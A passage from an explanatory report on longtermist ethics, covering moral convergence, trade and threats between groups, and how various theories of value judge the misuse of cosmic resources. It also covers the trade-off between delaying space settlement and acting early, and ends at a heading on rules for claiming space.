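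Further reflection might push people apart. If changes of moral opinion resemble random steps, the expected distance between two people who start with the same views grows with the square root of the time they spend thinking, so a hundred times as much thought would leave them ten times as far apart. This assumes that no view has better arguments behind it than its rivals. If one does, reflection would tend to move people toward it, and two honest thinkers may end up closer than they began.

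Attitudes to slavery and the rights of women have improved enormously, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that societies tend towards better values. People judge the past by modern values, so history would look like progress towards those values in any case. Much of the progress also came from oppressed people who organised and protested. Chickens, which people kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither can future people who might never exist or digital minds designed to enjoy servitude.

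Advice from AI systems much smarter than humans could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which probably cause a good deal of moral disagreement. But people may not want the advice. Most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after a thousand years of careful thought, they would give the money to strangers instead. Politicians likewise choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice.

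Wealth is a more promising route. Once people have all the food, comfort and entertainment they want, even a weak wish to do good might decide how they spend the rest of their money. Forethought accepts that this should increase altruistic spending but doubts that it would dominate. Someone can want a second galaxy as much as the first, as a collector wants another stamp, or can want larger monuments than a rival has. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence about the far future, because today's billionaires still compete for status and influence that money can buy, but it does count against the idea that people automatically become generous when they are rich.

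The most fundamental argument is that people may not converge on the same values, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, many of them will probably seem alien to most people. People might learn them and not care, and if learning them inevitably changed what people wanted, some would prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, people reflect from their own intuitions and by their own rules, so they may not reach the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experience is best and which physical structure produces the most of it per unit of energy. Forethought thinks shared human preferences are far too weak to secure agreement in that much detail.

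If almost any happy, free society is close to the best possible, people already agree enough about what to aim for. The argument for pessimism therefore requires both that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great and that people disagree about which futures those are.

### Trade between groups

Most of the possible value might still be achieved even if only some people aimed at the good. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other 20 billion galaxies. The majority would get nearly everything it wanted, and the utilitarians would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. This is an example of moral trade, in which people with different values make a deal that each side thinks improves the world.

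Groups can trade whenever they value different things about the same resources. Some may want nearby stars while others don't mind where their stars are. Some may want to benefit soon while others are willing to wait, and cautious groups could sell distant galaxies that aliens might already have claimed. Two groups can also share a good. If hedonists want bliss and another group wants wisdom, they might create people who have both. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts much easier to enforce and to find deals that nobody would notice today.

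Trade works badly when every group wants as many galaxies as possible. Two groups with equal shares can at most double what each gets, and only if they find a good that is nearly perfect for both. Surprisingly, similar groups may gain the least from trade. For example, two religions that worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

The outcome then depends heavily on the share of resources that people with good values hold before trading. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people whose preferences grow in proportion to resources as they are in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would be about one in 100 of that group. If wealth is evenly spread and people with limited wants sell their distant galaxies cheaply, altruists would end up with about 1% of those galaxies.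 Only some altruists would hold the correct view, so the share going to people with that view would probably be below 1%.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a kind of trade that could work even then. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilizations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilizations. Acting separately, they would all choose the simulations. If they all agreed to create flourishing civilizations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by their own values.

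The agreement is hard to keep because everyone is tempted to cheat, whatever the others do. Suppose one galaxy of flourishing is worth 1 to each person, and a galaxy of their own simulations is worth 1,000. If everyone else keeps the agreement, a person who keeps it gets 1,000,000, while a person who breaks it gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999. Governments solve this problem today by collecting taxes. Forethought had hoped that better technology would let voluntary contracts solve it instead, but found the temptation surprisingly hard to remove. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute to it.

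This is a reason to spread power widely under a government that can tax. A single ruler with the same preferences would fill every galaxy with simulations of himself, because there would be no contributions from others to make generosity worthwhile to him. Such a government also requires less altruism, since people who care only slightly about a common goal would still vote to fund it.

The result depends on what people want. If they always spend a fixed share of their wealth on each kind of good, as much behaviour today suggests, they won't spend more on shared goods just because those goods are cheaper. People also have to share a worthwhile goal, and Forethought notes that a common goal could be worthless or cruel.

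### Threats and blocked trades

The same ability to make binding deals would help people make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his galaxies. If he gives them up, he loses resources, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he would rather Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no one carries out a threat.

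Threats that people carry out could greatly reduce total value, because suffering may count for more than happiness. If suffering gets ten times as much weight, the top of MacAskill's range, using 5% of resources to cause it cancels more than half of the value produced by the other 95%. With equal weights, the same 5% would reduce the total only to 90% of what it would be if all resources produced happiness.

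Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth. There is little public research on them, partly because researchers worry that writing about threats could encourage them. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, or whether people would agree on a legal system that reliably prevents them. This is a major gap in the case for relying on trade.

Laws can also stop good trades. A majority might ban something it finds distasteful but a minority values above everything else. MacAskill and finm (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, compare this with bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as outlawing some of the best experiences money can buy. Delay could also prevent good trades. People who could still use more money for ordinary comforts might sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply, but once they are all enormously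 rich, they may want the galaxies for themselves.

Concentrated power is the other obstacle. Suppose 10% of people have good values. If one person chosen at random rules everything, there is a 10% chance that all the galaxies go to good uses. If everyone holds an equal share and nobody trades, 10% of the galaxies certainly do. The expected amount is the same in both cases. But as one commenter on MacAskill and finm pointed out, concentrating power does harm by removing the chance to trade, which might have turned that 10% share into much more. People who gain great power are also unlikely to be a random sample, and their values may well be worse than average.

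### Would the greedy settlers win?

Even a society with good values and fair institutions might lose control of its future to competitors. Settlers who spend nothing on happiness could expand faster than those who spend something on it, and eventually own everything. Forethought lists this kind of evolutionary pressure among the things that could stop humanity from choosing its future.

Carl Shulman has argued that spreading happiness through space is hardly harder than just expanding. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations that set out at about the same time. One wants to fill the stars with rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. The first can send out the same self-replicating probes as the second, at nearly the same speed, and wait to create happy lives until there is nothing left to settle.

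The probes would have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. Shulman supposes that these would add perhaps one part in a billion to the large amount of information the probes already need to navigate and build. Since data is only a small part of a probe's mass, he guesses that the extra instructions might slow it by a trillionth. Over a journey of ten billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, less than four days' travel at light speed. Shortening the probes' reach by a trillionth would lose about 0.06 of one galaxy out of the 20 billion. Chance events such as collisions with dust would matter far more.

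The argument only works if the journey has a limit. In an endless universe full of unclaimed galaxies, even a trillionth would eventually add up, and the faster probes would surround the slower ones. The accelerating expansion of space prevents this by putting everything beyond a certain distance out of reach. The instructions also have to survive billions of years of copying. Computers can compare spare copies and correct errors, so Shulman expects harmful changes to be many orders of magnitude rarer than mutations in living things.

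Both civilizations might burn huge amounts of matter to speed up their frontier probes, for example by taking apart whole solar systems for fuel. Happiness-seekers would do this only while it gained them more resources than it used. They could stop as the reachable universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they settled. If the two civilizations split everything evenly and wasted nothing, the result would be half as good as if the happiness-seekers had taken it all.

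The argument answers the worry about competition quite well, but it assumes that a civilization already has good aims and the patience to postpone them for billions of years, and that galaxies are fairly easy to defend. If galaxies are hard to defend, the happiness-seekers may have to spend much of their resources on protection, or use them before someone takes them. Their share will depend mostly on how many of the early probes they launch.

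Some good might also come about without anyone aiming at it. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the baker's self-interest, not his kindness, and billions of people pursuing their own gain have made the world far richer. If the best experiences are also the ones people would choose for themselves, self-interest could fill the universe with them. Forethought sees some merit in this argument but points out that the best experiences may be possible only for very different kinds of minds, which self-interest gives nobody a reason to create. People who want knowledge or great works of engineering as a means to something else will probably also produce less of them than people who want them for their own sake.

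MacAskill once put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of the best feasible one. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5–10%, as Forethought reports. He reached that range by judgement rather than calculation, so its overlap with the five-factor model's result is a coincidence. In MacAskill and finm, he adds that the range leaves out the risk of astronomical suffering, which could make the true figure much lower.

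## Which views about value make misuse a great loss?

Whether a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people would achieve most of what humanity could achieve, or almost none of it, depends mainly on how much value extra resources can add. Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how hard it is to come close to the best possible future. They consider all the ways the future could go if civilization survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. They call a view fussy if it counts very few of these futures as mostly great, say fewer than 1%, and easygoing if it counts many. On a fussy view, a surviving civilization will waste most of its resources unless it aims carefully for the best outcome.

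### If value grows in proportion to resources

On a linear view, twice as many resources can produce twice as much value. A society that used the whole Milky Way perfectly and left the other 20 billion galaxies alone would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else would have put those galaxies to very good use. A common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve about 10⁻²² of that value, because the reachable universe has about 10²² stars.

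Settling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either. On a linear view, each region adds its value independently of what happens elsewhere, so the value of a future is roughly:

$$V = s \times q$$

Here s is the share of reachable resources that a civilization uses, and q is the average value it gets from each unit, as a share of what the best use would give per unit. A civilization that settles 90% of the galaxies and gets 10% of the possible value from each unit has a future worth 0.09. For its future to be mostly great, s and q must both exceed one half.

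The average value per unit may be low because some uses of matter could be far better than others. If regions add value independently, some arrangement of matter gives the most value per unit, and the best possible future consists of copies of it. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a short, blissful experience in a computer the size of a sugar cube. Suppose one use in a thousand is that good and the rest are worth a hundredth as much. A civilization that didn't aim for the best use would then get about 1.1% of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that uncertainty about how much better the best use is has a similar effect. If it is equally likely to be twice or a thousand times as good as an ordinary one, it is 501 times as good in expectation. But that figure takes the ordinary use as the unit of value. As a share of the best use, the ordinary one is worth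 about 25% on average, which is still a large loss but a much smaller one than 501 times would imply.

Even for total utilitarians, extra galaxies might add less and less value. They might use the galaxies to look for a way to create infinite value, or to bargain with whoever runs our universe if it is a simulation. They would try the most promising approaches first, so later galaxies would achieve less. Forethought replies in a footnote that a civilization would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual, so few futures would come close to the best.

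A more common complaint is that linear views are fanatical. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is about 10¹⁷ times as valuable as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a linear view only ranks outcomes, so someone could accept the ranking and still think it wrong to take the gamble. They admit that even the ranking seems wrong, which is one reason to think that value has a ceiling.

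Value could also grow more slowly than resources without having a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside because they combine the problems of bounded views with the fanaticism of linear ones. How fussy these views are depends on how quickly value grows. A perfect Milky Way is worth only about 0.000007 as much as the best future if value grows with the square root of the number of well-used stars, but about half as much if it grows with the logarithm.

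### If the whole universe has a ceiling

Suppose there is a limit to how good the universe as a whole can be. For example, its value might be W/(W + k), where W is the total amount of good in it and k is the amount that would take it halfway to a ceiling of 1. If other civilizations produce an amount Z and humanity adds h, humanity's contribution is:

$$\frac{Z+h}{Z+h+k} - \frac{Z}{Z+k} = \frac{k\,h}{(Z+k)(Z+k+h)}$$

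When Z is much larger than h, the denominator hardly changes as h grows, so humanity's contribution is almost proportional to h and this bounded view is linear in practice. For example, if other civilizations produce a million times as much good as humanity ever could, then humanity would achieve about 50.00003% of what it could with all of its reachable resources by using half of them perfectly.

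Moorhouse and MacAskill think Z is probably enormous. According to leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, so there are very likely a great many alien civilizations that nobody on Earth will ever see.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove similar results for several views on which the value of a population isn't simply a sum over its members. One is average utilitarianism, on which a world is as good as its average level of wellbeing. Adding n people with average wellbeing w to a background population of N people with average wellbeing a changes the overall average by:

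$$\frac{n\,(w-a)}{N+n}$$

If N is much larger than n, the change is almost proportional to n(w − a). An average utilitarian would therefore make the same choices as someone with a critical-level view whose threshold is the average wellbeing of everyone else.

In one of their examples, ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. Someone can either raise them all to 2 or create any number of new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers the first option, because the second can't raise the average above 1.5. But suppose that 100 trillion other people also exist, or once existed, with an average wellbeing of 1. Raising the ten billion from 1 to 2 then lifts the overall average by only 0.0001. Creating about 20 billion new people does just as much good, and creating a trillion does about 50 times as much.

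This independently supports the claim that a large universe makes many views effectively linear, but the support has limits. How large the background population has to be depends on the options being compared. Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, but only plausibly larger than everyone who could ever live in the part of the universe we can affect. Comparisons between futures that fill billions of galaxies depend on that less certain claim. Whether human expansion counts as a gain or a loss also depends on how well off the background population is. If aliens are happier on average than future humans would be, an average utilitarian would count human expansion as a loss.

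The argument also does not apply to some curves with a ceiling, because it assumes that the curve flattens gradually. If the value of the universe is 1 − e^(−W/k), other civilizations reduce the value of everything humanity might do by the same factor, e^(−Z/k), which cancels out of every comparison. If k equals the good in one common-sense utopia, that utopia would achieve 63% of the best feasible value, however many aliens there are. A serious drawback is that losses on this curve grow exponentially. A future whose bad parts outweighed its good ones by a hundred star systems' worth would be more than 10⁴³ times as bad as the best future is good. Extinction would then be better than even a tiny chance of such a future.

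### If humanity's contribution has a ceiling

A view could instead cap the value of the difference humanity makes, regardless of what happens in the rest of the universe. Common-sense utopia would then be nearly as good as the best outcome, but only if the cap is low. If it took a galaxy's worth of good to reach half the cap, a common-sense utopia around one star would still be worth almost nothing compared with the best.

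Suppose that one star system's worth of good is enough to get halfway. On this view, g star systems' worth of good is worth:

$$v(g) = \frac{g}{g+1}$$

Almost every future contains some bad things as well, and there are two ways to include them. Someone who counts separately works out v for the good things and v for the bad things, then subtracts one from the other. Someone who counts jointly first subtracts the amount of bad from the amount of good, then works out v for what remains:

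$$\text{separately: } v(g) - v(b) \qquad\qquad \text{jointly: } v(g-b)$$

The table applies both methods to a civilization that has settled all 10²² stars, where the lives around some stars are as bad as the lives around the others are good.

| Bad star systems | Value, counting separately | Value, counting jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
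| 4 in every 10 | almost 0 | 1 |
| Exactly half | 0 | 0 |

If good and bad things are counted separately, one bad star system in 10²² halves the value of the future. The value of the good things has almost reached its ceiling, so adding more can't make up for the bad ones. A tiny amount of suffering in every star system could cause the same loss. In a society of a hundred billion people, one part in 10²² is about one second of suffering for one person every 3,200 years. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such a view is as fussy as a linear one, because under it only a future with essentially nothing bad is mostly great.

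The result is worse if suffering gets more weight. If v still limits how good a future can be but badness grows in proportion to the number of bad star systems, one bad system cancels all the value of the other 10²², and two would make the whole future worse than extinction.

One commenter on MacAskill and finm found separate counting implausible because it is hard to say what the unit should be. If people count moments, every toothache counts as a bad. If they count whole lives, a happy life with some pain in it is simply good, and only lives that are bad overall count against the future. If they count galaxies, nearly all suffering is absorbed into each galaxy's total, and the result is close to joint counting. So the worry about one second in 3,200 years depends on a choice of unit that the argument doesn't justify.

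Joint counting gives an easygoing view, on which a civilization could make four in ten star systems as bad as the others are good and still have a nearly perfect future. But it also leads to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. When the good and bad star systems exactly balance, the future is worth the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star then raises the future's value to 0.5, which is hard to believe when nothing else in the 10²² star systems has changed.

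A variant that the commenter proposed, similar to an earlier suggestion by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, avoids this problem. The variant multiplies people's average wellbeing by a factor that grows with population but levels off. Adding one happy star system to a universe of 10²² barely changes the average, so it doesn't change the overall verdict. MacAskill granted this but replied that near-term extinction would probably look very good on such a view, at least if negative value has no lower limit. The variant is also less easygoing than it looks. Once the population is large enough, only average wellbeing matters, so a future with a tenth of the best achievable average is worth only a tenth as much as the best future, however large it is.

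A ceiling on the difference humanity makes also leads to odd choices whether people count separately or jointly. Suppose a distant alien civilization is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, in units of one star system's good. Humanity can follow plan A, which adds 4 in either case, or plan B, which adds 15 if the aliens are worth nothing and adds nothing if they are worth 10. The universe ends up with 4 or 14 under plan A and with 10 or 15 under plan B, so plan B is better for the universe. But with the ceiling, humanity's difference is worth 0.8 under plan A and about 0.47 on average under plan B, so someone with this view would choose plan A.

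The last difficulty is how bad a future can be. If value has a lower limit as well as an upper limit, extra suffering barely lowers the value of a world that is already terrible. Suppose the formula above also applies to suffering, and a world contains 999 star systems of suffering and nothing good. Its value is −0.999, and no amount of extra suffering can take it below −1. If happiness and suffering are counted separately, it would be worth adding any amount of suffering to get a five-hundredth of a star system's worth of happiness. If they are counted jointly, it would be worth taking a 99% risk of unlimited suffering for a 1% chance of cancelling out the existing suffering.

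Removing the floor avoids these choices but makes extinction more attractive. If the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a roughly 1-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels out a near-certainty of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that the most plausible easygoing view is also unusually likely to favour extinction. They note that extinction might still be bad if aliens would then settle this part of the universe and be even more likely than humans to create something terrible.

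Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. Their case against joint counting seems strong, but it applies to particular formulas, and all theories of population ethics have some consequences that are hard to accept. A strong intuition that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be should count as some evidence for easygoing views, even if nobody has yet turned it into a satisfactory formula.

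### If nobody knows which view is right

Someone who is unsure which of these views is right has to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill use three views and give each a one-third chance of being right. The first is linear. The second has a ceiling on how good a future can be and a floor on how bad it can be. The third has the same ceiling but no floor.

They consider two policies. The safety-focused policy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused policy has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. In the table, which uses their illustrative values, the near-best future counts as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst.

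| | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

Averaged across the three views, the safety-focused option is worth about 0.53, the same as common-sense utopia, and the upside-focused option is worth about −333. On the third view, a 10% chance of the worst future lowers the upside-focused option's value by 1,000, and nothing on the other two views can make up for that. Anyone who gives the third view more than about a one-in-5,000 chance, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, would have to choose the safety-focused option.

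But this average arbitrarily treats the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future as equal on all three views. Each view implies how large its gaps are relative to one another, but not relative to the gaps on another view. Similarly, we can't tell which of two maps has the larger scale from the relative distances within each map.

People could instead match the scales by assuming that the gap between the worst and the best feasible future, or between the worst future and extinction, is the same size on every view. They could also match the views in pairs. On the linear view and the view without a floor, badness grows in proportion to the amount of suffering. These two views agree about every choice that involves only suffering, so it seems natural to treat the worst future as equally bad on both. The two views with a ceiling agree about every choice among good futures,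 so it seems natural to treat the best future as equally good on both. Together, these two matches make the best feasible future worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on each of the others.

The next table recalculates the example under each assumption. The numbers for the two options are comparable only within a row.

| What the views agree about | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option | Common-sense utopia, as a share of the best feasible future |
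|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 53% |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | 40% |
| Matched in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | 0.03% |

The ranking reverses because each method gives a different view the most influence. When extinction and the best future are assigned the same values on every view, the view without a floor has by far the most at stake. Matching the worst futures instead removes that advantage, since a 10% chance of dystopia is then equally bad on all three views. Matching the views in pairs restores the linear view's enormous upside, which the first method shrank. The upside-focused option then ranks first as long as the linear view has more than about an 8% chance of being right, with the remaining probability split evenly between the other views.

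The last column matters most for misuse. Settling for common-sense utopia loses about half of the achievable value under the first method and more than 99.9% when people match the views in pairs, even though both methods use the same three views and probabilities.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against using the best or worst feasible future as a fixed point. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the linear view, the discovery made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. Someone who kept that future's value at 1 on every view would have had to cut the linear view's influence over ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that a moral view should matter less because the universe turned out to be bigger. In the discussion of MacAskill and finm, MacAskill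 said that matching views at extinction and the best future is a big mistake that looks natural only because of the notation.

A fifth method spreads influence more evenly by giving every view the same variance in value across a fixed range of possible outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this more plausible. On their assumptions, it makes the two options almost equally good, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. They draw no strong conclusions but suggest that a fair comparison should give the linear view the most influence over choices among good futures. As a counterargument, they mention that people who didn't yet know what the world was like might want the linear view to have most of its influence in worlds where they could create far more value than in ours, which would leave it very little influence here.

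### Objections to the scale

Critics could also object that the scale doesn't measure anything worth caring about, because if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, people should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guarantee of many wonderful futures.

Part of the horror of gambling with extinction comes from imagining that everyone alive might die. Moorhouse and MacAskill try to remove it by placing the possible extinction a few hundred years from now. They also separate what people should hope for from what they should do. Someone could hope that the gamble happens by chance and still think that nobody has the right to impose it on others. These replies make the conclusion easier to accept, but many people would probably still prefer the guaranteed world.

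Another reply is that refusing the gamble might reflect caution about risk. Pettigrew's discussion of extinction includes a simple risk-averse rule that squares the chance of doing better, which makes a 60% chance of the best future worth 0.36. So someone could value common-sense utopia at 0.4 and still refuse. The rule wouldn't justify refusing on a linear view, where common-sense utopia is worth about 10⁻²². Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the best future would be worth 10⁻¹⁸ after squaring, or 10,000 times as much.

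A deeper objection is that some futures may not be comparable. Someone might think that a small, peaceful world and a galaxy full of strange, blissful minds are good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Gambles then couldn't be used to assign the small world a single value. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside, but they call it a very substantive assumption that any two options are comparable. In a footnote, they cite the philosopher Erik Carlson, who has shown that value can still be measured on some views where some options can't be compared.

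Tarsney and Thomas mention one way to handle the gaps, which is to use a set of value scales and count one outcome as better than another only if it scores higher on all of them. If the three views above are the scales, the best feasible future is still better than common-sense utopia, but there is no single answer to how much better, since the utopia is worth anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.8. The utopia is also neither better nor worse than a 10% chance of the best feasible future. People with this kind of view can agree that misuse is a loss without agreeing that it is nearly as bad as extinction.

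Moorhouse raised another concern about the scale in 2026, in the online *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Describing a future as worth 0.00001 of the best makes it sound barren or hollow, and he thinks it would be a mistake to see it that way. The joy, freedom and discovery in such a future would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. A common-sense utopia has about twelve times as many people as the world today, all wonderfully happy. Its score on a linear view is tiny only because the best feasible future is so much better.

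In the same thread, Moorhouse described some easygoing positions that he thinks are "not totally doomed". People might value whatever turns out to be truly valuable and trust future societies to find it. Or they might mainly want their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid anything repugnant, perhaps with the help of trade. The second position has the same weakness as separate counting, because a repugnant practice in even one distant galaxy would disappoint the people who hold it.

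### The three losses, view by view

The table compares delay, extinction and misuse on each kind of view, including person-affecting and suffering-focused views, which the formulas above don't cover.

| View | A year's delay | Extinction | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Loses about one part in 5.5 billion | Loses everything the surviving future would have been worth | Usually loses most of the achievable value, and nearly all of it if civilization stays in one galaxy |
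| Ceiling on the whole universe | Same as linear, if other civilizations produce far more than humanity could and the curve flattens gradually | Same as linear | Same as linear |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, counting jointly | Loses practically nothing | Loses nearly all achievable value, if the future would have been good overall | Loses little, as long as good things clearly outweigh bad ones |
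| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, counting separately | Loses practically nothing | Loses a great deal if the future would have been almost free of suffering, and otherwise little | Loses most of the value if even a few star systems go badly, and otherwise little |
| Person-affecting | Loses nothing through receding galaxies, but may cost people now alive their lives or much longer ones | Loses the remaining years of people now alive | Loses only what existing people miss |
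| Suffering-focused | May be a gain, because it postpones settlement | May be a gain, because it prevents future suffering | A great loss if it creates suffering, and no loss if resources simply go unused |

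## Is it worth waiting in order to use the resources better?

A civilization might do well to put off settling other stars until it has worked out what to do with them, because delay loses very little of what is achievable and misuse may lose most of it. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much better the civilization would use the resources afterward and on what could go wrong in the meantime.

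### The break-even rule

Suppose a civilization waits d years before it sets out. Let g be the share of reachable resources that each year of delay loses, about one part in 5.5 billion. Let m be the extra risk of catastrophe that each year of waiting adds, and x the proportional gain in F that the wait brings. Leaving now is worth S × F. Leaving after the wait is worth:

$$S(1-m)^d \times F(1+x) \times (1-gd)$$

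Waiting is better if the three changes multiply to more than 1. As long as the losses are small, that is roughly the same as:

$$x > d\,(g + m)$$

Over 100 years, receding galaxies reduce the value by about two parts in 100 million. If waiting also adds a 0.01% risk of catastrophe each year, that risk reduces the value by about 1%. F then has to rise by 1%, from 10% to about 10.1%, to make the wait worthwhile. The loss from the risk is about 550,000 times the loss from receding galaxies, and the two are equal only if waiting adds a risk of one in 5.5 billion a year. Alien rivals a billion light years away would raise the loss of galaxies eightfold, but it would still be far smaller than the loss from the risk.

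The table shows how far F has to rise from 10% for waits of different lengths.

| Length of wait | No extra risk | 0.001% a year | 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10.0000002% | 10.01% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 years | 10.000002% | 10.1% | 11.1% | 27.2% |
| 10,000 years | 10.00002% | 11.1% | 27.2% | no rise is enough |
| 1 million years | 10.002% | no rise is enough | no rise is enough | no rise is enough |

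Waiting can raise F, the share of the resources' potential value that is achieved, to at most 100%. If F would be 10% without waiting, and each year of delay adds a 0.01% risk of extinction, waiting longer than about 23,000 years can't be worthwhile. On an easygoing view that already puts F at 80%, the limit is about 2,200 years.

By the same reasoning, waiting another year is worth it only while F's proportional growth rate exceeds g + m. Suppose careful thought closed 0.1% of the remaining gap between F and 100% each year, and the extra risk was 0.01% a year. The best time to leave would be after about 2,300 years, when F had reached 91%. The chance of a catastrophe before then would be 20%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows why even a patient civilization wouldn't wait for certainty.

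m should include only the risk that waiting adds. People in many star systems could survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, so waiting prolongs the period in which one disaster could kill everyone. But settlement might also create dangers. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, lists disasters that could spread from one star system to a whole galaxy, such as a bubble of altered physics that expands at the speed of light. If one system in a million set one off, a galaxy with a billion settled systems would almost certainly suffer one. Nobody knows whether such disasters are possible. If they are, a civilization that used the wait to guard against them might lower its total risk, which would make m negative.

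### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and Ord have both promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes a passage in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years and called that "actually absolutely nothing" next to billions of years. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes a summary of other suggested lengths, in which Ord proposes centuries or more, Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the writer Wei Dai thousands or millions.

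MacAskill is right about the galaxies, since a 10,000-year delay would lose less than two parts in a million of them. But an extra risk of 0.01% a year would add up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over that time. Even if a million-year reflection raised F from 10% to 100%, it could be worthwhile only if the extra risk stayed below about one in 430,000 a year. This is why supporters put the long reflection after "existential security", the point at which humanity has reduced existential risk to a very low level and can keep it there.

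Humanity may not be able to take those steps in that order. According to the forum entry *Long reflection*, critics including Hanson think that reaching existential security may already require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of human minds, which the reflection was supposed to inform. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai says he thinks humanity can't be secure until the reflection is largely finished, because people who reason badly could get stuck on a wrong answer or stop early out of overconfidence. If he is right, m stays well above zero for much of the wait.

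In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill offers a broader idea, of which the long reflection is one version. Viatopia is an intermediate stage at which a society is already heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares aiming for it to lost hikers climbing to higher ground before they know where they are going. He contrasts this approach with utopianism, which picks a final destination now, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to decide whether to speed up or slow down when many huge problems arrive together.

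The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, and his provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as debates in which better arguments win over time.

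Viatopia doesn't require banning anything for a fixed number of years, so it is easier to defend than the long reflection, but it is also vaguer. MacAskill wants viatopia to keep many futures open and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but a society may have to give up some of one to get the other.

### Decisions that expire

A civilization can also act now and make its decisions temporary. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly claimed in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. In a society with fast AI systems, the time limit could be measured by the amount of computation done instead of calendar years.

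Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its founders started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought warns that rival groups might spend huge resources fighting for influence each time a temporary agreement came up for renewal.

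Expiry dates on claims to cosmic resources work only while somebody can enforce them. If people on Earth voted not to renew the claim of a settler 100 light years away, the news would take a century to arrive, and the settler could ignore it. So temporary terms may suit rules on Earth, but people have to decide who can claim a distant star before anyone leaves.

### Rules on claiming space

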